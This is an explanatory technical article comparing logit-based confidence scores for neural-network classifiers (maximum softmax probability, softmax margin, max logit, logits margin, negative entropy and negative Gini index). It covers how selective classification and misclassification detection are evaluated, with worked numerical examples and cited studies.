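# Logit-based confidence scores compared: softmax margin, max logit, logits margin, negative entropy and negative Gini index

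## Logits, softmax and how a confidence score is judged

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most neural-network classifiers produce a raw number, called a logit, for each class and predict the class with the largest logit. The logits also carry some information about how likely the prediction is to be right, which a logit-based confidence score condenses into a single number. The usual score is the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class. Five common alternatives (softmax margin, max logit, logits margin, negative entropy and negative Gini index) use the same logits in other ways. None of them needs retraining or tuning, so anyone who has the logits can swap one score for another with little effort. Whether the swap helps depends on how well each score separates right predictions from wrong ones.

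### From logits to a probability

Suppose an image classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and for some photograph it outputs the logits z = (2, 1, 0). The prediction is cat. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)),

where C is the number of classes. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities come out as 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The largest of them, 0.665, is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

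Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels, so (12, 11, 10) gives the same three probabilities as (2, 1, 0). Changing the differences between logits can change the probabilities a lot. For example, raising only the cat logit from 2 to 4 increases the MSP to 0.936.

The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that its outputs are accurate probabilities, although people read them that way. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 91 per cent. If softmax outputs equalled the true class probabilities, MSP would be the best possible score for avoiding errors, which is one reason it serves as the baseline.

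### Why only the order counts

Selective classification means accepting a prediction when its confidence score reaches a threshold and rejecting it otherwise. A rejected case goes to a person, a larger model, or whatever handled such cases before. The idea is decades old. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), using MSP, which they called "softmax response", as one of their scores. An operator usually either caps the error rate among accepted predictions and accepts as many as possible, or fixes the share to accept and aims for the fewest errors (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, 2024).

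Geifman and El-Yaniv took the first approach, using half of the validation images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to pick a threshold that would hold errors to 1 per cent, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing that target. On the other half, the classifier accepted 78.6 per cent of the images and misclassified 0.92 per cent of those. With nothing rejected, its error rate was about 6.5 per cent.

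Misclassification detection uses the same score to detect errors, so correct predictions should score higher than wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel set up this task for vision, language and speech, and proposed MSP as the baseline.

Both tasks use the score only to rank predictions. As the threshold drops, predictions are accepted in order from most to least confident, so the set accepted at 60 per cent coverage is the top 60 per cent of the ranking. Replacing MSP with its logarithm or its square changes the threshold needed for that coverage, but the ranking and the accepted predictions stay the same. This holds for any strictly increasing transformation of any score. Two scores with quite different ranges can therefore be interchangeable for these tasks.

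In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude that adjusting a score with an increasing function does not change the accepted predictions or their error rate, however much it improves the stated probabilities. Histogram binning is an exception because it gives every score within an interval the same value, which erases the order inside that interval. The function must also act on the score itself. Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax can make two inputs swap places in the ranking, because the new MSP depends on every logit and cannot be calculated from the old MSP alone.

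### Measuring the order

Take five predictions, listed from most to least confident, that turn out right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Accepting them one at a time gives this:

| Accepted | Latest prediction | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2 | 2/5 |

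Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. At full coverage, selective risk is the classifier's ordinary error rate. Rejecting more predictions usually lowers the risk, but not always. Here, the risk is higher when three predictions are accepted than when four are.

The most direct way to read the curve is to start from the accuracy required of accepted predictions. Requiring at least 75 per cent allows coverage of up to 80 per cent, while requiring 90 per cent leaves only the top two predictions. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) calls the largest coverage at a required accuracy SAC (selective accuracy constraint). The paper examines 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard benchmark of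 photographs, with MSP as the score. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not exceed 95 per cent accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer with lower overall accuracy, exceeded it at every coverage below 50 per cent.

SAC needs a target, and often there isn't one. The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, condenses the whole curve instead. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, define it as the mean of the selective risks R_1, …, R_n at the n possible coverages:

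AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n.

For the five predictions, this is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5 = 0.197. Lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this number as the expected error rate when the coverage is picked at random.

An ideal order would place the three right predictions first. The risks would then be 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC would be 0.130. It cannot reach zero, because high coverage forces the two errors in. A random order has an expected risk of 0.4 at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.4. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, use these two reference points to define the normalised version:

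NAURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (error rate − ideal AURC).

The example gives (0.197 − 0.130) / (0.4 − 0.130), or about 0.25. A perfect ranking scores 0, a random one scores 1, and one worse than random scores above 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from signal detection and is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If five predictions, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, they form six pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Only one pair is in the wrong order, because the error in third place scores above the right prediction in fourth, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, and a score no better than chance gets 0.5. Galil and colleagues found values between 0.77 and 0.88 on ImageNet, with a median of 0.85.

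Small differences in how AURC is calculated affect published values. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over random orderings of tied predictions, so their order in the file doesn't affect the result. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, measures the area under them, and divides it by the width of the coverage range. This changes the AURC from 0.197 to 0.196 for the actual order above, and from 0.130 to 0.113 for the ideal order. The discrepancy shrinks as the test set grows, and is tiny with thousands of images.

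### Accuracy and ranking in one number

AURC depends on both the classifier's error rate and how well the confidence score ranks its predictions, so a perfect ranking and a random one can have nearly the same AURC. Geifman and colleagues had a network with a 29 per cent error rate on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, and calculated that a perfect ranking of its predictions would have an AURC of 0.048. A network with a 5 per cent error rate and a random ranking has an AURC of 0.05.

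Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the ideal AURC, which gives the "excess" AURC. Galil and colleagues showed that subtraction is not enough, using two models that give every prediction the same confidence, one 20 per cent accurate and the other 80 per cent. Neither model's confidence scores rank its predictions, but their excess AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178 respectively. NAURC divides the excess AURC by its value for a random order, which gives both models a score of 1. The same ratio appears as "relative AURC" in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra.

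The difficulty mostly goes away when several scores are compared on one classifier. None of the scores changes the predicted class, so the error rate and the ideal AURC are fixed, and any difference in AURC comes from how each score ranks the predictions. AURC and NAURC therefore put the scores in the same order. The normalisation matters when results from different classifiers are averaged or compared.

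AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't account for the number of errors. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took a network that was 95.3 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and made its 300 least confident correct predictions, out of 10,000, wrong, changing nothing else. The altered network was clearly worse, yet its AUROC rose from 93.7 to 98.1 per cent because the new errors all ranked low in confidence, as errors should. Its AURC became 38 per cent worse. Ding and colleagues conclude that, of the two measures, only AURC is reliable when the underlying predictions differ. Galil and colleagues favour AUROC and SAC for comparing models of different accuracy, since an improvement in AURC might come from accuracy alone. The choice of measure depends on the purpose, with AURC suited to choosing between complete systems and AUROC to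 studying how well each one ranks its own predictions.

At equal accuracy the two measures are much closer. Ding and colleagues prove that one ROC curve lies above another everywhere exactly when the corresponding risk-coverage curve lies below everywhere. But curves often cross, and then the areas can disagree. Compare these two orders, each with two errors in five:

- wrong, right, right, right, wrong: AUROC 0.50, AURC 0.497
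- right, wrong, wrong, right, right: AUROC 0.33, AURC 0.413

AUROC is better for the first order and AURC for the second, because the two measures weight errors near the top differently. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) rewrites AURC as a weighted average of errors, where an error in position k has weight 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n. An early error weighs more because it stays in the accepted set at every later coverage and makes up a larger share of that set while the set is small. For five predictions the weights are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20, so an error in first place counts about eleven times as much as one in last place. In AUROC, an error adds a penalty of one unit for each correct prediction ranked below it, so the penalty grows far more evenly toward the top.

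Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found the effect in real data. On CIFAR-10 they compared two systems, one of which had both the higher accuracy and the higher AUROC. Its AURC was nevertheless worse. The cause was a few very confident errors out of 446, and the images behind such errors were ambiguous or carried the wrong label. Traub and colleagues propose a replacement, AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones. It follows directly from accuracy a and AUROC:

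AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2.

In a comparison of thirteen scoring methods on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. AURC gives heavy weight to high-confidence errors, and whether that is a flaw depends on the use. An operator who will accept only the safest tenth of cases has good reason to care about those errors. But if the test set has faulty labels, a few images can decide the result. A score that leads on both AURC and AUROC is therefore a safer choice than one that leads on only one of them.

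In their usual form, all these measures weight errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same confidence ranks have equal AURC, even if one system's errors are far more serious.

### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated when its values match observed accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the predictions given 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Calibration only makes sense for scores between 0 and 1. Max logit can still rank predictions well, even though it is not a probability, because a ranking can use any real number.

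Galil and colleagues use two imaginary models that forecast share prices to show that a model can be well calibrated but rank its forecasts badly, or the reverse. Model A is right 95 per cent of the time and always assigns a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its confidence scores don't help separate right forecasts from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right only 40 per cent of the time, but assigns 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is poor, with an ECE of 0.4, but its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. An investor who ignores every forecast marked 0.4 will never lose money on Model B. AURC is still better for Model A, at 0.05 against about 0.23 for B by the standard formula (Galil and colleagues print 0.12), because B makes many more errors at full coverage. NAURC is 1 for A and 0 for B.

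Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme case in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, where the confidence score is the true probability that each prediction is right, raised to the power of 1,000. This score still ranks predictions in the best possible order, but it gives a prediction with a 99 per cent chance of being right a confidence of about 0.00004.

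In Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 experiment, maximum softmax probability (MSP) reached an AUROC of 93 per cent, although the wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80 per cent. They took this as a sign that softmax probabilities are misleading when read directly as confidence. The 80 per cent average doesn't by itself prove miscalibration, since even a calibrated classifier is wrong on one in five predictions made with 80 per cent confidence. Together, the two results show that errors can have high confidence and still rank below most correct predictions.

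The separation also means that a good AURC is not evidence that the probabilities are trustworthy. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images across different places, measured a performance gap of 0.136 with ordinary AURC and 0.315 when a loss that depends on the predicted probabilities replaced the error count. The 0.136 figure is the relevant one for deciding which predictions to reject. A weather forecaster, however, has to give a probability every day and cannot abstain, so calibration matters and the ability to reject predictions is of no use.

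## The five scores: definitions and what each one measures

Each alternative to MSP reduces the same vector of logits to a single number in a different way. In the formulas below, classes are ranked by logit for each input, from largest to smallest, so z_1 and p_1 belong to the predicted class and z_2 and p_2 to the runner-up. C is the number of classes, and all logarithms are natural. The last column gives each score for the cat photograph, which has logits (2, 1, 0) and probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

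| Score | Formula | Range | Logits used | Value for (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (baseline) | p_1 | 1/C to 1 | all | 0.67 |
| Softmax margin | p_1 − p_2 | 0 to 1 | all, through p_1 and p_2 | 0.42 |
| Max logit | z_1 | any real number | the largest | 2 |
| Logits margin | z_1 − z_2 | 0 upwards, no limit | the largest two | 1 |
| Negative entropy | p_1 log p_1 + … + p_C log p_C | −log C to 0 | all | −0.83 |
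| Negative Gini index | p_1² + … + p_C² − 1 | 1/C − 1 to 0 | all | −0.49 |

For all five scores, a higher value means more confidence. Entropy and the Gini index measure uncertainty, so negating them makes higher values mean more confidence.

### Softmax margin

The softmax margin is the probability of the predicted class minus the probability of the second most likely class, p_1 - p_2. It is 0 when the two are tied and approaches 1 when the predicted class has nearly all the probability. The other classes also affect the margin, because the softmax divides by a sum over all classes. If the logit of a third class rises and the other logits stay fixed, p_1 and p_2 shrink by the same factor, and so does the difference between them.

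*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the score the "margin of confidence". Cattelan and Silva cite *What classifiers know what they don't?* by Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) for it, where it is called the "softmax gap". Belghazi and Lopez-Paz credit the gap to Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018) and used it for a different task. They trained classifiers on 266 ImageNet classes and tested whether various uncertainty measures could distinguish images of those classes from images of 266 others.

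*Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) lists the margin among the popular uncertainty measures, along with entropy and a "least confident" measure, and cites a 2009 survey by Settles for the view that none is best in general. The paper uses the margin because its method has to penalise inputs for which as few as two labels are likely. In its plots for a simple classifier, only the margin gave near-maximum uncertainty along the boundaries between two classes.

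For example, suppose three classes have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The softmax margin is 0, its minimum. MSP is 0.5, above its minimum of 0.33, and negative entropy is −0.69, above its minimum of −1.10. Ruling out the third class raises MSP and negative entropy but not the softmax margin.

### Logits margin

The logits margin makes the same comparison before the softmax. Both p_1 and p_2 have the same denominator, which cancels when one divides the other:

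p_1 / p_2 = exp(z_1 − z_2), so z_1 − z_2 = log(p_1 / p_2).

The logits margin is the log of the ratio between the top two class probabilities, whereas the softmax margin is the difference between them. A logits margin of 1 means that the predicted class is about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 3 means about 20 times. The probabilities of the remaining classes don't affect the logits margin.

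Substituting p_2 = p_1 exp(−(z_1 − z_2)) into the softmax margin links the two margins:

p_1 − p_2 = p_1 × (1 − exp(−(z_1 − z_2))).

The softmax margin is therefore MSP multiplied by a factor that depends only on the logits margin. When the logits margin is 5, this factor is 0.993, so the softmax margin almost equals MSP. The logits margin has no upper limit.

This is probably the oldest of the five scores as a way of rejecting predictions. Cattelan and Silva trace it to *Handwritten zip code recognition with multilayer networks*, a 1990 paper by Le Cun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs, but the same laboratory had used the idea a couple of years earlier. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, presented by Denker, Gardner and colleagues at a 1988 conference, describes a system for reading digits from real US mail. A misread digit sends the envelope to the wrong place,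 which costs more than having the Post Office sort it by other means, so the system measured confidence by comparing the network's most active output with the second most active. With nothing rejected, the error rate was about 6 per cent. Rejecting 14 per cent of the images reduced it to 1 per cent of the remainder.

A year later, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, accepted a digit only if the largest output was above one threshold, the second largest was below another, and the difference between them was above a third. This rule reduced the error rate on the full test set from 3.4 per cent to 1 per cent by rejecting 5.7 per cent of the digits. On the handwritten digits alone, it had to reject 9 per cent for the same error rate. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the thresholds on the test set itself, as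 they point out. Training pushed each output towards +1 for the right class and −1 for the others, so the outputs weren't softmax logits and the rule is a precursor of the logits margin rather than the same score.

The logits margin can also be traced to support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries. With two classes, the distance from an input to the boundary is a natural measure of confidence. With more classes, each class has its own weight vector and raw output, and the gap between the top two outputs replaces that distance. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) applies this gap to neural networks and calls it the "confidence margin", which is exactly the logits margin. The paper also defines a "geometric margin", which first divides each output by the length of that class's weight vector and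 so compares actual distances. The logits margin skips this division, so a class with a long weight vector can have a large logit without the input being any further from that class's plane. However, the logits margin needs only the logits, while the geometric margin also needs the last layer's weights.

Streeter (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models*, used the score with modern image classifiers under the name "logit gap". A cascade first runs a model that needs little compute and calls a more demanding one only if the first abstains, so it needs a rule for abstaining. Streeter fitted a logistic regression on 25,000 ImageNet images to predict whether a classifier was right from its entropy, MSP and logit gap. On another 25,000 images, thresholding the logit gap alone gave almost the same trade-off between accuracy and abstention as the fitted model. The classifier,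 Inception-v3, was 77 per cent accurate overall and more than 95 per cent accurate on the 44 per cent of images with the largest gaps. MSP and entropy therefore added very little to the logit gap for this network, but the result may not hold for others.

In one of the resulting cascades, the first stage was a small network that kept an image, instead of passing it on, only if the logit gap was at least 1.98. At that threshold, the predicted class is about 7.2 times as probable as the runner-up. The first stage kept 40 per cent of the images and classified 88 per cent of those correctly. Later stages used more compute and had lower thresholds, between 1.2 and 1.7, and the last stage classified all the remaining images.

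### Negative entropy

Entropy comes from Shannon's theory of information (1948). The quantity −log p_k measures how surprising class k would be, and entropy is the average surprise of a class drawn at random from the softmax probabilities. If one class has all the probability, negative entropy is 0. If all classes are equally likely, it takes its lowest value, −log C, which is −1.10 for three classes and −6.91 for a thousand. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* describes entropy as reflecting the "peakedness" of the distribution.

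Negative entropy depends on the probability of every class, and many unlikely classes together can lower it a surprising amount. For example, if a thousand-class model gives the predicted class probability 0.9 and a single rival the other 0.1, negative entropy is −0.33. If the other 999 classes share the 0.1 equally, it falls to −1.02, even though no rival is close to the predicted class. MSP is 0.9 in both cases. Entropy can therefore reflect information that MSP leaves out, but it is also affected by anything arbitrary in the probabilities of the unlikely classes.

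Cattelan and Silva again cite Belghazi and Lopez-Paz for entropy as a confidence score, but this use is also older. Streeter, for example, illustrates abstention with a rule that rejects an input when its entropy is too high.

### Negative Gini index and DOCTOR

The Gini index used here measures diversity, and its formula differs from that of the Gini coefficient used for income inequality. If a label and a guess are drawn independently from the softmax probabilities, the chance that they agree is the sum of squared probabilities, G = p_1² + … + p_C². The Gini index is the chance that they disagree, 1 − G. For the cat photograph, G is 0.51, so the negative Gini index is −0.49. MSP is the chance of agreement when the guess is always the predicted class and only the label is random, which is p_1, or 0.67 for the photograph.

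Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, proposed G for detecting misclassifications. They began with the ideal rule, which rejects a prediction when the odds that it is wrong exceed some threshold γ. The true odds are unknown, so DOCTOR estimates the probability of error from the softmax output in one of two ways, as 1 − G or as 1 − p_1. This gives two rules:

- D_α rejects when 1 − G > γG.
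- D_β rejects when 1 − p_1 > γp_1.

Cattelan and Silva show that neither rule creates a new ranking. Adding G to both sides of the inequality for D_α gives 1 > (1 + γ)G, so the rule rejects exactly when G < 1/(1 + γ). Subtracting 1 from G gives the negative Gini index, which ranks predictions in the same order. The same step for D_β gives p_1 < 1/(1 + γ), which is a threshold on MSP. Some papers write DOCTOR's score differently. Liang and colleagues, for example, use 1 − 1/G, which increases with G and so also preserves the ranking.

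These equivalences apply when DOCTOR uses only the softmax probabilities. Granese and colleagues also describe a version that uses the network's gradients to perturb the input before scoring it, so its score is no longer a function of the original logits.

Granese and colleagues report different results for D_β and MSP, which should be impossible if both rank predictions identically. Cattelan and Silva suspect a numerical cause, because an ROC curve calculated from a limited number of thresholds is only approximate and the two rules' thresholds are spaced differently. Using every observed score as a threshold avoids the problem. Small gaps between MSP and DOCTOR in older comparisons may therefore be numerical artifacts.

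The Gini ranking isn't identical to the MSP ranking, but it is close, because the sum of squares always satisfies

p_1² ≤ G ≤ p_1.

The lower bound holds because G contains p_1² and adds only non-negative terms. The upper bound holds because no p_k exceeds p_1, so each p_k² is at most p_1 × p_k. Their sum G is therefore at most p_1 × (p_1 + … + p_C), which equals p_1 because the probabilities sum to 1. A more general inequality in *DOCTOR* gives the same two bounds when the softmax probabilities are exactly right.

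The classes other than the predicted one share a probability of 1 − p_1, so the sum of their squared probabilities cannot exceed (1 − p_1)². G therefore lies between p_1² and a tighter upper bound, p_1² + (1 − p_1)². For a prediction with an MSP of 0.95, G is between 0.9025 and 0.905, so any other prediction with an MSP above 0.952 also ranks higher by the Gini index. At an MSP of 0.6, G can be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.52, and only an MSP above about 0.72 guarantees a higher Gini rank. The two scores can rank uncertain predictions differently, but they rarely do so for confident ones. Liang and colleagues found that DOCTOR's risk-coverage curve almost coincided with the one for MSP, and left it out of their plots.

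Negative entropy belongs to the same family. Rényi entropy is a generalisation of Shannon's entropy with an adjustable order, and a higher order gives the most probable class more influence. Shannon's entropy has order one, −log G has order two, and −log p_1 is the limit as the order goes to infinity. Rényi entropy never increases with its order, so

negative entropy ≤ log G ≤ log p_1.

For the cat photograph these are −0.83, −0.67 and −0.41. The Gini index is therefore between entropy and MSP in its sensitivity to the less likely classes. In the thousand-class example above, spreading the remaining 0.1 over the 999 other classes changes the negative Gini index only from −0.18 to −0.19. Granese and colleagues also note the connection to Rényi entropy, although their formula differs from the standard one by a factor of two.

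### Max logit

Max logit is the simplest of the five, as it takes the largest logit and ignores everything else. It measures how strongly the network's last layer responds for the predicted class, with no direct comparison to the other classes. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows how it relates to MSP:

log p_1 = z_1 − LSE(z), so z_1 = log p_1 + LSE(z),

where LSE(z) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)) is the log-sum-exp of the logits. For the cat photograph, this is −0.41 + 2.41 = 2. The log-sum-exp is a smoothed version of the maximum and always lies between z_1 and z_1 + log C, so it tracks the overall height of the logits. Since log p_1 ranks predictions exactly as MSP does, max logit amounts to MSP with this height added. It can beat MSP only if the height helps to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

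Cattelan and Silva credit max logit to *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2022), by Hendrycks and colleagues, which used it to detect unfamiliar inputs. There is less reason to expect an advantage in detecting misclassifications. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, compared three scores on ImageNet with a ResNet-34, a standard image network. MSP and DOCTOR's Gini score clearly separated right from wrong predictions, but the energy score, which is the log-sum-exp apart from its sign, did not. This comparison covers only one network, but it directly tests the log-sum-exp term that max logit adds to log MSP. Simple probability-based scores also led in misclassification detection in a wider benchmark on smaller image datasets, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation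 and Training Paradigm Shifts* by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025).

There is a more basic difficulty, which comes from the way most classifiers learn. The usual training objective is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class y:

loss = −log p_y = LSE(z) − z_y.

Adding a constant c to all the logits raises both terms by c, so their difference, the loss, stays the same. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit k is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for every other class. These derivatives sum to 1 − 1 = 0, so the loss doesn't favour raising or lowering the average logit. Cattelan and Silva conclude that trained logits can end up with an arbitrary offset.

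An offset that is the same for every input would raise all the max logits equally and leave their ranking unchanged, but an offset that varies between inputs can distort the ranking. The loss doesn't penalize a network for outputting (2, 1, 0) for one photograph and (12, 11, 10) for another, yet max logit gives the second photograph a much higher score. The old zip-code network's outputs had fixed targets of +1 and −1, so raising all of them together would have moved them away from their targets. A threshold on the largest output therefore made more sense there than it does for softmax logits.

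The loss does not determine the offset, but other parts of training may. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that most produce logits with a mean close to zero, though a few have means far from zero. The zero-sum gradient probably explains why most means are near zero. The final layer usually starts with small random weights, and plain gradient descent does not change the sum of those weights across classes. Weight decay, a common addition that pulls all weights towards zero, shrinks that sum.

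When the mean logit is zero for every input, max logit equals the gap between the largest logit and the average logit, while the logits margin is the gap between the largest and the second largest. The average includes every class, however improbable, so in a model with a thousand classes, the logits of hundreds of irrelevant classes affect max logit.

Anyone who receives only probabilities, for example from a commercial service, can easily calculate every score except max logit, which depends on the offset that the softmax discards. The logits margin, for instance, is log(p_1/p_2). Taking logarithms of the probabilities gives a valid set of logits but doesn't recover the original offset. The largest of these logits is log p_1, which gives the same ranking as MSP.

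### What shifting and rescaling the logits changes

The table shows how each score's ranking of predictions responds to changes in the logits that don't alter any predicted class. "Same" means the order of predictions cannot change.

| Change | MSP | Softmax margin | Max logit | Logits margin | Negative entropy | Negative Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to one input's logits | same | same | can change | same | same | same |
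| Add one constant to all inputs' logits | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| Multiply all inputs' logits by one positive constant | can change | can change | same | same | can change | can change |
| Multiply each input's logits by its own positive constant | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Alter only the logits below the top two | can change | can change | same | same | can change | can change |

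The third row matters most for comparing the scores. Doubling every logit in the data set doubles every max logit and every logits margin, which leaves both orders intact. The softmax-based scores behave differently because the gaps between logits enter them through exponentials. For MSP,

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2)) + … + exp(−(z_1 − z_C))).

Multiplying the logits by a large constant shrinks all the exponentials, but it shrinks those for wide gaps much more, so the nearest rival class dominates the sum. A small constant makes the exponentials more alike, so distant rivals contribute nearly as much as close ones. Changing the constant can therefore reverse the ranking of an input with one close rival and an input with many distant ones.

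Liang and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial problem with four overlapping classes and the best possible classifier. They multiplied its logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. The predictions stayed the same, but the risk-coverage curves for MSP, DOCTOR's score and negative entropy all changed, approaching the curve for the logits margin as the scale grew. Liang and colleagues find this disturbing, since anyone could make a softmax-based score look better or worse by rescaling the logits, without affecting accuracy. Logits have no natural scale, so a result such as "MSP beats the logits margin on this network" holds for the scale at which the network happens to produce them. Temperature scaling also changes this scale, because it divides all logits by one number.

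With only two classes, MSP and four of the five alternatives rank predictions identically at any common scale, and only max logit can give a different order. The four alternatives and MSP all increase with the logits margin, m = z_1 − z_2. MSP is p_1 = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), the softmax margin is 2p_1 − 1, and the negative Gini index is −2p_1(1 − p_1). Negative entropy also increases with m.

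## Cases in which the scores rank predictions differently

With two classes, MSP and every alternative except max logit rise with the logits margin m, so they rank predictions in the same order. MSP is p_1 = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) and the softmax margin is 2p_1 − 1, so both rise with m. For negative entropy and the negative Gini index, it is enough to show that they rise with p_1.

- The negative Gini index is −2p_1(1 − p_1). Its derivative with respect to p_1 is 4p_1 − 2, which is positive whenever p_1 is above one half.
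- Negative entropy is p_1 log p_1 + (1 − p_1) log(1 − p_1). Its derivative with respect to p_1 is log(p_1/(1 − p_1)), which equals m and is therefore positive unless the classes tie.

With two classes, max logit can rank predictions differently from the other scores because it also depends on the offset shared by both logits. For the logits (2, 1) and (12, 11.5), the logits margins are 1 and 0.5 and the maximum softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.62, so both scores rank the first prediction higher. Max logit ranks the second higher, since its values are 2 and 12. It agrees with the other scores only if something fixes the offset. For example, if the two logits always sum to zero, max logit is half the logits margin.

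*Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) trains binary classifiers by choosing the most uncertain examples to label. It implements only MSP because, for these classifiers, the softmax margin and entropy would choose the same examples.

With three or more classes, p_1 no longer determines the other probabilities, and the scores start to disagree.

### Four pairs of predictions

The table gives every score for eight predictions, grouped in four pairs. The predictions are labelled A to H, but C in a formula is still the number of classes. If one prediction in a pair has fewer classes than the other, it is padded to the same number with classes whose probabilities are too small to affect the values shown. Probabilities alone don't determine max logit, so its column uses log p_k as the logit of class k. Bold marks the higher score in each pair.

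| | Probabilities | MSP | Softmax margin | Logits margin | Negative entropy | Negative Gini | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.44, nine classes sharing 0.01 | **0.55** | 0.11 | 0.22 | **−0.76** | **−0.50** | **−0.60** |
| B | 0.50, ten classes at 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.45** | **2.30** | −1.84 | −0.73 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **0.60** | **0.40** | **1.10** | −0.95 | −0.56 | **−0.51** |
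| D | 0.58, 0.42, 0 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.32 | **−0.68** | **−0.49** | −0.54 |
| E | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | **0.90** | **0.85** | 2.89 | **−0.39** | **−0.19** | **−0.11** |
| F | 0.80, twenty classes at 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.79 | **4.38** | −1.10 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| G | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.85 | **−0.61** | −0.42 | −0.36 |
| H | 0.8, a hundred classes at 0.002 | **0.80** | **0.80** | **5.99** | −1.42 | **−0.36** | **−0.22** |

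The two margins rank A and B in the opposite order from the other scores. Nearly all of A's probability is on two classes, in almost equal shares. B's predicted class has slightly less probability than A's but is ten times as probable as any other class. Both margins therefore rank B well above A, while MSP ranks A slightly above B.

C and D have almost the same MSP but distribute the remaining probability differently. The predicted class contributes 0.36 to C's sum of squares and 0.336 to D's. D's remaining probability is all on one class, which adds 0.176, while C's is split between two classes, which together add only 0.08. The Gini index therefore ranks D first, as does entropy. Both scores are higher when probability is more concentrated, even if it is concentrated on a class that the model did not predict.

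The softmax margin ranks E above F because the gap between the top two probabilities is larger for E (0.85 against 0.79). The logits margin is the only score that ranks F first, because it depends on the ratio of those probabilities, which is larger for F (80 against 18). F's other classes each have a low probability but together take 0.2. This lowers the softmax margin through p_1 but doesn't affect the logits margin.

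Entropy ranks G and H differently from the other scores. The hundred unlikely classes in H contribute 1.24 of its total entropy of 1.42, but only 0.0004 to its sum of squared probabilities. This is because squaring a small probability gives a much smaller value, in magnitude, than multiplying it by its logarithm.

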